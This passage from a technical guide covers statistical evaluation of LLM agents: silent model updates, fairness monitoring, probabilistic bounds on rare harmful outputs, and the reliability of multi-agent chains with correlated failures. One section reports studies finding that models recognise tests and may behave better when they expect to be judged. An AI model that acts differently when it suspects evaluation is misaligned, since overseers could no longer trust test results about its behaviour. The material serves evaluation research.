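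The best number of runs per input also depends on cost, because someone has to write and check each new case. Zhou and colleagues calculate this number as √((W × c)/(B × r)), where c is the cost of a new input and r is the cost of a run. On their benchmark, five runs per problem would be best only if a new problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as a run. If the shop cares only about a fixed list of cases, B no longer adds uncertainty, and the shop should spend its whole budget on repeated runs.

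### Updates that nobody announced

A verdict applies only to the version the team tested, and a model behind an online service can change without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an early case in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change in the version name.

Providers now offer more stable version names, but customers still can't verify which model a name refers to. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, and five documented a way to stay on one fixed version. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model customers were using was the same one the company had evaluated for safety. Even a fixed model can behave differently if the provider changes the instructions or filters around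 it.

Customers can watch for changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year per service. They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. The checks don't show whether a model got worse, so each likely change is a reason to rerun the acceptance test.

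*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for that rerun, the share of requests on which the old and new versions choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering or passing the case to a person. The measure needs a baseline when the agent's choices vary randomly between runs. If the support agent pays a refund in 90% of runs on a case and passes it to a person in the other 10%, two runs of the same version will differ 18% of the time. The shop should therefore measure how often two runs of the old version differ before it draws any conclusion from comparing the old version with the new one.

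### Agents that recognise a test

Realistic inputs don't help if the agent can still tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes how this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Suppose the support agent recognises 40% of the test conversations as tests and makes no mistakes in them, but makes mistakes in 2% of the rest. The test will show a failure rate of 1.2%. If the agent never suspects a test when it deals with real customers, its failure rate with them will be 2%. More runs would narrow the interval around 1.2% without correcting the underestimate.

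Several 2026 studies found that models distinguish tests from real use, though the studies measured different things. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier using the internal values of six models could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones. It scored above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not whether it affects what they do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

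A drop in how often a model mentions being tested is hard to interpret. According to Forkast, a news site, the evaluation group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being evaluated for alignment in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might only mention them less. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that expanded on the limits of its alignment tests, OpenAI likewise noted that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

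The shop can make it harder for the agent to recognize a test by starting from real customers' messages and giving the agent realistic tool results. It can't rule out that the agent will still recognize some tests, so it also needs to measure how the agent behaves after release.

### Monitoring a rate after release

Fairness has to be checked differently before and after release. Before release, Pham and colleagues' SOCRATES platform can check whether a network discriminates between individuals, meaning that it gives different results for two inputs that should be treated alike, such as applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. A monitor on live traffic can't check this directly, because each customer sends only one request and there is no matching request to compare it with. It can, however, compare how often the agent treats different groups correctly.

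Suppose the shop's contract allows the agent's approval rates for valid refund requests in English and German to differ by at most 5 percentage points. The shop checks this every month with no planned end, and each check adds another chance of error. One simple way to keep the total chance of error within 5% is to divide that limit among the checks, giving check number k a share of 5%/(k(k + 1)). The first check gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%.

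| | After month 1 | After month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid requests in English | 1,000, of which 92% granted | 12,000, of which 92% granted |
| Valid requests in German | 250, of which 84% granted | 3,000, of which 84% granted |
| Interval for the gap | 2.5 to 13.5 points | 5.4 to 10.6 points |
| Verdict on the 5-point limit | Inconclusive | Violated |

The observed gap is 8 points both times, but only the later interval is entirely above the limit. By the twelfth check, the margin of error is about 1.8 times that of an ordinary 95% interval because it accounts for the monthly checks.

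The count of valid requests is the hardest part to get right. The shop has no automatic way to tell that a refused request was valid, so people have to review a sample of the refusals in both languages. If German-speaking customers make more of the complicated requests, the gap may also exceed the 5-point limit even though the agent treats the same request the same way in either language. The shop could investigate this by translating a sample of German requests into English and running both versions, which is a metamorphic test.

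Totals since release also react slowly to a sudden change. If the agent granted 92% of valid requests for twelve months and then 60% in the thirteenth, the rate since release would fall only to 89.5%, assuming the same number of valid requests each month. A monitor for sudden changes should give more weight to recent results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* points to e-detectors, a version of the betting method designed to detect when a rate changes. After an alarm, the shop could rerun the release test on the current version, using recent conversations as inputs.

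## Bounding the probability of rare violations

Suppose the support agent promises a refund that nobody approved in one conversation out of a million. A test of 299 conversations has a 0.03% chance of catching this, and a test of 10,000 has a 1% chance. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the shop would need about three million clean runs. But if shops using the same agent handle a million conversations a day between them, the agent will make one such promise a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day is

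1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%,

and over a week it is 99.9%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how many harmful replies a test can miss when it tries each request only once. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked its most likely next token, it replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request from the same model, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Errors by the judge that labeled the replies may account for part of the increase, since a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies would flag about 63% of requests even if every reply were harmless.

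A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so anyone who can read those probabilities can calculate how likely a particular rare reply is without waiting for it to appear.

### The tree of possible replies

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use these probabilities to compute a lower bound on the chance of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. They treat the possible replies as a tree. The root is the empty reply, each branch adds a token, and the probability of a partial reply is the product of the probabilities along its path.

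This example uses a tree of two-word replies, which is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the shop has declined a refund, and the contract forbids the agent to write "refunded".

| First word | Second word | Probability of the reply | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry (99%) | declined (99.98%) | 98.9802% | No |
| Sorry (99%) | refunded (0.02%) | 0.0198% | Yes |
| Done (1%) | closed (97%) | 0.97% | No |
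| Done (1%) | refunded (3%) | 0.03% | Yes |

The true probability of a violation is 0.0198% + 0.03% = 0.0498%, or about one in 2,000. A search that has examined only the replies starting with "Done" gives a valid lower bound of 0.03%. Once it also examines the replies starting with "Sorry", the bound rises to the true value.

The sum can never be too high. The search counts only replies that break the rule, and it doesn't count any reply twice because each follows exactly one path. The branches it hasn't reached can only add to the total. Real replies are much longer, but the search doesn't have to follow them to the end. This rule is a safety property, so once "refunded" appears, nothing the agent writes afterwards can undo the violation, and the search can count the whole branch at that point.

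The full tree is far too large to explore, so Nazeri and colleagues use a heuristic to choose the next branch. It favours partial replies that are likely and that produce internal values in the model similar to those of harmful ones. If the heuristic is poor, the search uses up its budget on harmless branches and the bound stays low, perhaps at zero. A poor heuristic can't push the bound above the true value, because the probabilities come from the model and a separate checker determines what counts as harmful.

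### Valid bounds, sometimes very loose

Nazeri and colleagues tested three models with requests about making an explosive, robbing a bank and breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. In most experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. Each search had a budget of 1,000 tokens, as did ordinary sampling. For these results, the temperature was 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged (lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens), and the model could choose only from its 20 most likely tokens at each step.

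| Model | Request | Lower bound from the tree | Harmful share of sampled replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Explosive | 3 × 10^−14 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Explosive | 4 × 10^−7 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Wi-Fi | 4 × 10^−8 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Bank | 2 × 10^−8 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explosive | 2 × 10^−7 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bank | 8 × 10^−9 | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wi-Fi | 6 × 10^−16 | 10% |

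Across all settings, the non-zero bounds ranged from about 10^−39 to 10^−6. In the second row, Llama 3.2 3B gives a harmful reply at least once in about 2.5 million tries on average. Sampling found no harmful reply in that setting, so it gave a lower bound of zero.

In the last row, the tree bound is correct but too low to be useful. One in ten sampled replies was harmful, and even the lower end of the sampling interval, 2.7%, is nearly 50 trillion times the tree bound. Sampling is the better method when violations are common, while the tree search is useful when they are too rare to appear in a sample. But a developer who gets a tiny bound can't tell whether violations are rare or the search missed most of them.

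A lower bound can therefore show that a system violates its contract, but not that the system meets it. If the contract allows a harmful reply to this prompt at most once in ten million tries, a bound of 4 × 10^−7 shows a violation. A bound of 10^−16 doesn't settle the question, since the true probability could still be 10%. A contract that allows no harmful replies at all is too easy to violate. A language model gives every token some probability unless the program removes unlikely tokens, so almost any forbidden sentence is possible.

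### Bounding from both sides

The same tree can also give an upper bound if the search tracks harmless replies. Any unresolved reply might be a violation, so the upper bound is the harmful share plus the unresolved share. In the two-word example, a search that has examined only "Done" has an upper bound of 0.03% + 99% = 99.03%. If it has examined only "Sorry" instead, the lower bound is 0.0198% and the upper bound is 0.0198% + 1% = 1.0198%.

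In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) built a verifier that works this way and always expands the most likely unfinished reply. They tested prompts designed to elicit private email addresses, insecure code or toxic text. A prompt was "risky" if the verifier proved that the probability of a violation was above 10%, "safe" if it proved that the probability was at most 10%, and "open" if it proved neither. For insecure code, Qwen3-4B had 103 risky prompts, 54 safe and 143 open. Two other search orders used 1.3 to 2.4 times as many runs of the model but changed the number of risky prompts by at most two, as expected if search order affects the amount of computation but not soundness.

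Wadhwa and colleagues also wrote their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method and ran it with the same budget as theirs on 50 prompts per task. This version can't prove any prompt safe, and it proved fewer prompts risky than Wadhwa and colleagues' method did for both models. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, for example, it proved 12 prompts risky, compared with 19 for their method.

But BEAVER's upper bounds are far above one in a million. On insecure code, an average of 25% of Qwen3-4B's probability was still unresolved after about 1,160 runs of the model per prompt, and 15% after about 6,100. Even for email addresses, where replies had at most 16 tokens, the smallest average gap for any model was 0.4%. These bounds can show that a model meets a contract that tolerates violations in a tenth of replies. For a one-in-a-million limit, three million samples without a violation are still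 the more realistic evidence.

### A Markov chain from a process planner

Exploring the tree is easier when the model is small and its outputs are short. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) studies a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part. The model's input describes the part by six features, such as geometry and tolerance, which allow 7,840 different parts. Its output is a sequence of operations such as milling and grinding. The model's developers had trained eight versions on between 1% and 70% of the data. Every version trained on at least 15% reached 100% accuracy, meaning that its most likely plan matched the reference for every part in the test set.

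For each part, Spieker and colleagues turned the model into a Markov chain, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did with TaxiNet's error rates. Here the probabilities come straight from the model:

1. Each state is the plan written so far, and each transition adds a token with the model's own probability.
2. Tokens with a probability below 0.5% don't get states of their own. Their combined probability goes to a single state called "low probability", where the path ends. A path also ends there if its total probability falls below one in 10,000.
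3. Two other end states collect plans that break the output format and plans that exceed 20 steps.
4. The remaining paths end in complete plans, and a program labels each one according to whether its operations are in an acceptable order. One operation must first give the part its shape, then any refining operations follow, and finishing operations come last.

The model checker PRISM then evaluates formulas such as

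P=? [F ordered],

which asks for the probability of eventually reaching a complete plan in the right order. F is "eventually", as in LTL, and "P=?" asks for a probability instead of a yes or no. If PRISM's answer for the chain is a, the true probability for the model lies between a and a plus the probability that ended in the "low probability" and "too long" states. This is the same reasoning as in BEAVER.

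For the version trained on 15% of the data, complete plans received 90.7% of the probability on average, and all of them were in the right order. The other 9.3% went to the "low probability" state, where nobody checked the order. Perfect accuracy gives no information about this 9.3%, because the accuracy test covers only the most likely plan. Some of it must fall on badly ordered plans, since the model gives every token some probability, but the amount could be anything from almost nothing to the full 9.3%. This matters only if the program samples its plans, because a program that always takes the most likely token will never produce the badly ordered ones.

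Spieker and colleagues print only one rule-breaking plan, and it comes from a much weaker version of the model, trained on 1% of the data and only 47.8% accurate. The plan has a probability of 0.35% and starts with grinding, a finishing operation, before any operation has shaped the part. They found it by giving each transition a length of −log p, where p is the transition's probability, and computing the shortest path. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path is the most likely violation.

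The chains also reveal differences between versions that accuracy doesn't show. With the 15% version, the analysis proved for 58% of the test parts that the probability of a correctly ordered plan is at least 90%. With the 50% and 70% versions, it proved this for all the test parts. The 15% version could be better than this result suggests, because its unchecked plans count against it.

In a second experiment, violations were real and common. An 87-million-parameter model wrote molecules in a text notation, and a chemistry program checked whether each complete string described a possible molecule. For 181 of 200 starting strings, the chain contained at least one complete string that described an impossible molecule. With a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, building each chain took eight minutes on average on a laptop, compared with less than a second for the planner, which had 53 tokens.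 Spieker and colleagues did not test outputs much longer than 20 tokens.

### From one prompt to many

Nazeri and colleagues' bounds hold for one prompt, but users word the same request in different ways. Angell and colleagues used a language model to reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

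They calculated these figures with importance sampling, which samples from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the alteration. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, each appearance of that reply counts as one thousandth of an appearance. The method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The estimate is right on average but has no guaranteed margin of error. If the copy rarely writes some kind of harmful reply that the original does write, the estimate will usually be too low.

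Other methods estimate how often a randomly drawn input triggers a rare output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two approaches. One searches for inputs that trigger the output. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and calculates the output's probability from it, so it can work even when nobody can find a triggering input. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests both on models with one to four layers, for events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. The search often found no triggering inputs and returned zero, which is a more dangerous error for a safety decision than the overestimates that the fitted distribution tended to give.

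Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's replies. Their method, RareTrap, splits one rare event into several more common ones. In one test, the event was that Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated at least 20,000 tokens in response to a prompt. A tenth of the prompts led to more than 878 tokens. RareTrap generated variations on those prompts that also passed 878, and a tenth of these passed 1,719. A tenth of the next set passed 8,118, and 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000. The estimate is

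0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about one in 3,000, from 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with that many prompts would have produced about one such response. But the prompts were strings of tokens that a program had assembled from random numbers, and changing how it assembled them moved some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues warn that the figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

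*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. It estimates each prompt's probability of producing the behaviour and fits a curve to the ten highest values. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, with a tenfold increase in prompts. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 will have 1.7%.

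When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the worst prompt, 34% of forecasts were too low. The method assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so its forecasts don't account for new kinds of attack.

### Which methods give guarantees

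Wadhwa and colleagues extend their proofs to a distribution of prompts by drawing 300 at random, counting how many BEAVER proves risky, and calculating a Clopper–Pearson interval. For Llama 3.3 70B, BEAVER proved 155 of the 300 insecure-code prompts risky, so with 95% confidence at least 45.9% of prompts in the distribution are risky. The upper end of the interval, 57.4%, limits only the share that BEAVER can prove risky, because some of the prompts it left unresolved may be risky too. The distribution consisted of coding requests paired with instructions designed to provoke insecure code, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary users' prompts.

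| Method | Result | Guarantee | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | Lower bound for one prompt | Proof | Weights |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Both bounds for one prompt | Proof | Token probabilities |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, many prompts | Minimum share of risky prompts | 95% confidence | Token probabilities |
| Spieker and colleagues | Both bounds for one input | Proof | Token probabilities |
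| Angell and colleagues | Estimate for one prompt | None | Weights |
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Estimate over many inputs | None | Weights |
| Jones and colleagues | Forecast for more prompts | None | Token probabilities, or many replies per prompt |
| Eshra and colleagues | Estimate over artificial prompts | None | Replies |
| Plain sampling | Interval for a rate | 95% confidence | Replies |

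The proofs apply to one set of weights, one sampling method, a maximum reply length and a checker that defines what counts as a violation. A shop that rents its model through an online service usually can't get every token probability, so it would have to use a method that needs only replies, or ask the provider to run the analysis. Even with full access, the tree covers only the model's side of a conversation. The support agent's trace also contains customers' messages and tool results, for which the model doesn't supply probabilities.

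## Combining several agents that each have a contract

Suppose the shop splits refund work between two agents. A writer prepares each refund proposal, and a reviewer checks it before the payment tool runs. Tests show that each agent keeps its own contract in 90% of cases. The shop wants to know how often both agents keep their contracts, and how often both fail on the same case, because that is when a wrong refund gets through. Both rates depend on how much the agents' failures overlap, so the shop can't calculate them from the two 90% figures alone.

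*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) multiplies the agents' success rates, which is correct only if their failures are independent. Six months later, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption in a sequel, using two copies of one model, and found that when either copy failed, the other nearly always failed too.

### Hard rules, soft rules and recovery

In Bhardwaj's framework, a contract has preconditions, hard constraints, soft constraints and recovery actions. A single violation of a hard constraint breaks the contract, so the refund limit would be a hard constraint. A soft constraint, such as a polite tone, may be violated briefly if the agent recovers soon enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, a program handles recovery by sending the model a prompt that identifies the soft constraints it violated and requests a new reply.

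Let the soft score be the share of soft constraints that hold at a given step. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract if two statements are true of sessions that meet the preconditions:

- With probability at least p, every hard constraint holds at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the soft score falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose the writer has five soft constraints, with δ = 0.2 and k = 2. Here is a session of six steps.

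| Step | Hard constraints | Soft constraints met | Soft score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All met | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | Fine |
| 2 | All met | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | Within tolerance |
| 3 | All met | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | Too low, must recover by step 5 |
| 4 | All met | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | Still too low |
| 5 | All met | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | Recovered in time |
| 6 | All met | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | Fine |

This session meets both requirements. It would fail the soft requirement if the score were still 0.6 at step 5. It would also fail if the score dropped to 0.6 at step 6, because the session ends before the agent can recover. It would fail the hard requirement if the agent proposed €400 against an approval of €40 at any step, even if it corrected itself immediately. Showing that each requirement holds with probability p would take many such sessions.

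It is easy to set δ too loosely. With these settings, an agent that is rude in every message still satisfies the contract if it meets the other four soft constraints.

Bhardwaj also calculates how much recovery helps. Suppose an agent meets its constraints at each step with probability q, recovers from a violation in time with probability r, and has T independent steps. The probability of no violation at all is q^T. The probability that every violation is followed by a recovery is at least

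1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r).

With q = 99%, r = 95% and 100 steps, the two figures are 37% and 95%. The exact probability is (1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))^T, which still decays exponentially, though about 20 times more slowly in this example. Bhardwaj describes the improvement as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but the linear formula is only a lower bound on this probability.

### A model of drift

Behavioural drift is the gradual movement of an agent's behaviour away from its contract. Bhardwaj measures it with a score D between 0 and 1. By default, 60% of the score is the weighted share of constraints that the agent violates. The other 40% measures how much the agent's recent mix of actions differs from the mix in a reference session that followed the contract.

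The framework models drift as a tug of war:

change in D per unit of time = α − γD + random noise.

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts if nothing corrects it, and γ is the strength of the correction. The correction grows with D, so the average settles where the two cancel out, at

D* = α/γ.

If α is 0.02 per turn and γ is 0.2 per turn, D* is 0.1. Doubling γ, the strength of the correction, would halve D*. This result depends on the model's assumptions that α and γ stay constant and that the correction is proportional to the drift. Bhardwaj highlights the case where γ is larger than α, which puts D* below 1, but this guarantees little because the score can't exceed 1 anyway.

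The paper reports "D* < 0.27", but this figure comes from the highest drift observed in the experiments, 0.264, and isn't an estimate of α/γ. The measurements also don't fit the model, in which average drift changes fastest at the start of a session and then levels off. GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by turn 12, when the sessions ended. The sessions were too short to show whether it would have levelled off later. Bhardwaj computed no drift for agents without a contract, so the experiments don't show that contracts reduced drift.

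### What the 1,980 sessions measured

Bhardwaj ran 1,980 live sessions using the same ten financial-advice tasks, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the replies met the constraints. In 420 of the sessions, seven models worked with or without a contract for six turns. Another 240 sessions lasted 12 turns, 720 included hostile or contradictory prompts, and 600 used contracts with some parts removed. The paper's 200 separate benchmark scenarios are invented traces with the violations already labelled, so they test the checking program rather than any agent.

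In the main result, agents with a contract detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without one missed. The difference is statistically very large, but it was certain in advance because an agent without a contract has no soft constraints and no monitor, so it can't detect a violation. The sequel acknowledges this and treats the result as a measure of the value of monitoring.

The paper's data don't support Bhardwaj's explanation that contracts reveal violations that were there all along. When Bhardwaj ran the sessions recorded without a contract through the same evaluator, it found only 0 to 0.3 soft violations per session. If the explanation were right, it should have found about as many as in the sessions with a contract. Either agents that received the rules broke more of them, or the evaluator didn't treat the two groups alike.

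GPT-5.2's counts suggest a measurement problem. It averaged 6.07 soft violations in six turns, with so little variation that nearly every session must have had exactly six. One violation per turn looks more like a constraint that is violated no matter what the agent writes than like mistakes by the agent.

The comparison is fairer for hard constraints, because the evaluator applied them to both groups. On average, agents met 97.3% of them with a contract and 96.1% without. The improvement was statistically significant for two models, Mistral Large 3 (from 83.8% to 88.2%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (from 91.4% to 94.6%). But these are averages over individual constraints, whereas the contract allows no hard violations. Mistral Large 3 still averaged more than four hard violations per session with a contract.

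The sessions also provide little evidence about recovery. Removing recovery left the average number of soft violations unchanged to two decimal places for all four models tested. Independent sessions would almost never match this closely, so the figures probably come from one set of sessions scored in several ways, although the paper describes the sessions as independent.

### Two agents at 90%

Bhardwaj first requires two agents' contracts to be compatible before the agents can be combined in a chain. The writer's output must have the form the reviewer expects and satisfy the reviewer's preconditions, even after the writer recovers from a violation. The reviewer's contract also must not forbid anything the writer's contract allows. This last condition is stricter than many companies would want, because they couldn't let the writer email customers but forbid the reviewer to do so.

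If the contracts fit and failures are independent, the chain's success rate is at least the product of the success rates of its agents and handoffs. For five agents at 95% and four handoffs at 98%, this bound is 0.95^5 × 0.98^4, or about 71%.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of cases, but their failures are not assumed to be independent. Let x be the probability that both fail on the same case. Each fails in 10% of cases, so at least one fails in 20% − x of cases, and both succeed in 80% + x. The value of x can be anything from 0 to 10%.

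| Overlap of failures | Both succeed | Exactly one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Independent | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Always together | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The reviewer is a backup, since a wrong refund goes out only if both agents fail. If each agent fails in 10% of cases and their failures always coincide, the reviewer catches nothing, and wrong refunds go out in 10% of cases instead of the 1% that independence predicts. Suppose instead that one agent calculates the refund and another explains it to the customer. This is a chain, because the case goes well only if both succeed. Shared failures help a chain because the same number of failures affects fewer cases. With the same failure rates, the chain succeeds 90% of the time if failures always coincide, compared with 81% if they are independent.

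Bhardwaj warned in the first paper that a chain of agents sharing a model might be less reliable than the product of their individual reliabilities. The sequel reverses this, because if two agents tend to fail together, treating their failures as independent underestimates the chain's reliability and overestimates the protection that a backup gives.

Majority votes carry the same risk. If three agents each succeed in 90% of cases and fail independently, two or more fail in 2.8% of cases. If all three always fail together, the vote fails in 10% of cases, the same as a single agent. The failure rate can reach 15%, worse than a single agent, if every failure involves exactly two of the three. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that whatever combines the votes can fail too. If it fails in 1% of cases, adding agents can't bring the system's failure rate below 1%.

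### Two copies of one model

Some designs assume that agents fail independently. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) starts by assuming this of calls to one model with different random seeds, though it also analyses what happens if the assumption is relaxed. Different seeds can vary the wording of an answer, but every copy of the model has the same weights and therefore the same gaps in what it learned.

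Bhardwaj and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance, then measured the overlap in 18,000 missions. Each mission was a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. One agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code scored both. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The second ran each of three models for 6,000 missions.

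| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, among missions where either fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% | 37% | 36% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Smaller model, same vendor | 39% | 51% | 38% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Model from another vendor | 38% | 37% | 33% | 79.4% | 107 |

With two copies of the same model, at least one agent failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 of those. Both failed in 36.3% of all missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if failures were independent, and both succeeded in 59.7%, compared with an expected 38.1%. In these data, a chain, which needs both agents to succeed, therefore does better than it would if failures were independent, and a backup, which fails only when both agents fail, does much worse.

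Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but using a different vendor as well didn't reduce it further. The share of failures in common was higher with the other vendor's model (79.4%) than with the smaller model from the same vendor (73.6%). This is because the smaller model often failed alone, which lowers the share without making its failures less connected to the first agent's.

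The odds ratio avoids this problem. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded, so 1 means no association. On this measure, the results for the two different models are too close to separate statistically. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted a difference between vendors but report finding none. They chose the odds ratio after seeing the data, but the measure they had registered also showed less association with the other vendor's model than with a second copy. With only one model in each group, the result is a weak guide to choosing vendors.

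Even with a different model, most failures were shared. *More Agents, More Reliable?* notes that agents built on different models may still share a prompt template, an evidence source and some training data. Some missions may also be harder than others. If every model struggles with one kind of refund calculation, two agents will fail together on it however different they are. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but in either case a shop that pays for a second opinion gets one that often fails on the same missions as the first.

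Another possible cause is that the first agent's mistake misled the second, which received the first one's output. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes such cascades, in which an agent accepts a flawed input and builds on it. But in two smaller experiments, the agents worked separately on the same mission without seeing each other's answers, and they still tended to fail together. The association was again strongest between two copies of one model.

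The 90% figure shouldn't be applied to every pair of agents. It comes from mid-sized models that gave short outputs with little randomness in sampling and failed more than a third of the missions. In a smaller test, the first agent, Grok 4.5, failed only 33 of 1,901 missions. The second agent failed all 33 of those and 80 others, so both agents failed in 29% of the missions where at least one did. That is far below 90%, but if the agents had failed independently, we would expect only about two joint failures instead of 33.

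### A lower bound from partial measurements

Unless the agents are known to fail independently, or something else is known about how their failures overlap, the guaranteed success rate of a chain can be very low. A chain of four agents that each succeed in 75% of cases has a guaranteed rate of zero, because each agent could fail in a different quarter of the cases.

Measuring how often agents succeed together gives a much tighter bound than measuring each agent separately. Suppose three agents each succeed in 90% of cases. From this alone, we know only that all three succeed in between 70% and 90% of cases. Now suppose tests show that each pair succeeds together in 88% of cases. Agent A then succeeds while B fails in 2% of cases, and succeeds while C fails in 2%. A therefore succeeds while at least one of the others fails in at most 4% of cases, so all three succeed in at least 90% − 4% =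 86%. All three can't succeed together more often than any pair does, so the upper limit is 88%.

For larger groups, Bhardwaj and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for finding the lowest or highest value of a quantity under linear constraints. Four agents can succeed and fail in 16 patterns. The program finds the lowest possible probability that all four succeed, given that the probabilities of the 16 patterns must add up to 1 and agree with the measured rates. Because the measurements come from a limited number of missions, each rate may lie anywhere in a confidence interval, and the intervals are wide enough to contain all the true rates at once with 95% confidence. The resulting lower bound requires no assumption about how the agents' failures are related, but it does assume that the missions are independent of each other.

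They tested this on four copies of Mistral Small in 717 missions, and all four succeeded in 53.3% of them. From the ten success rates of single agents and pairs, the program certified a floor of 24.55% for this rate. Adding the four rates at which three agents succeed together raised the floor to 41.16%.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the limited sample. If the measured rates were exact, the ten measurements alone would put the answer between 50.8% and 55.7%. Running more missions would therefore raise the lower bound considerably.

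A simpler method works for these data, though, because all four agents worked on the same missions. One can count how often all four succeeded and calculate an ordinary confidence interval, which has a lower limit of about 50%. Linear programming is more useful when a team has tested agents in pairs or threes but never all together. It becomes impractical for large groups because each additional agent doubles the number of patterns.

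### When more data make a bound worse

Another option is to fit a statistical model of how the agents' failures overlap. A common model assumes that one hidden factor, such as task difficulty, affects all the agents, and that its effect has a particular mathematical form. The team then uses the model to estimate whatever it hasn't measured. If the assumed form is wrong, the estimates can be wrong too, and the team may not be able to tell from its measurements.

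Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two cases that look identical in tests of single agents and pairs. In both, each of three agents succeeds in 60% of missions and each pair succeeds together in 46.5%. All three succeed together in 39.2% of missions in the case that fits the model, but in only 33.0% in the other. Fitting the model to the results for single agents and pairs gives an estimate of 39.2% in both cases.

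With a small sample, the confidence interval around 39.2% may be wide enough to include the true value, 33.0%. As the sample grows, the interval narrows around 39.2% and excludes the true value. In simulations of the second case, the lower bound that should be correct in 95% of trials was correct in 36% with 250 missions and in only 1% with 2,000. In the case that fits the model, it was correct in 94% to 96% of trials. The linear program's lower bound was correct in all 1,600 trials, because it allows for every pattern of overlap that agrees with the measurements.

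### Contracts for stages instead of agents

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, instead give a single agent three layers of checks. Each layer has its own contract, and the guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. Their example is a care robot that must visit three rooms and bring water to residents who need it.

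| Layer | When it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Reject a plan that enters a room during a rest period |
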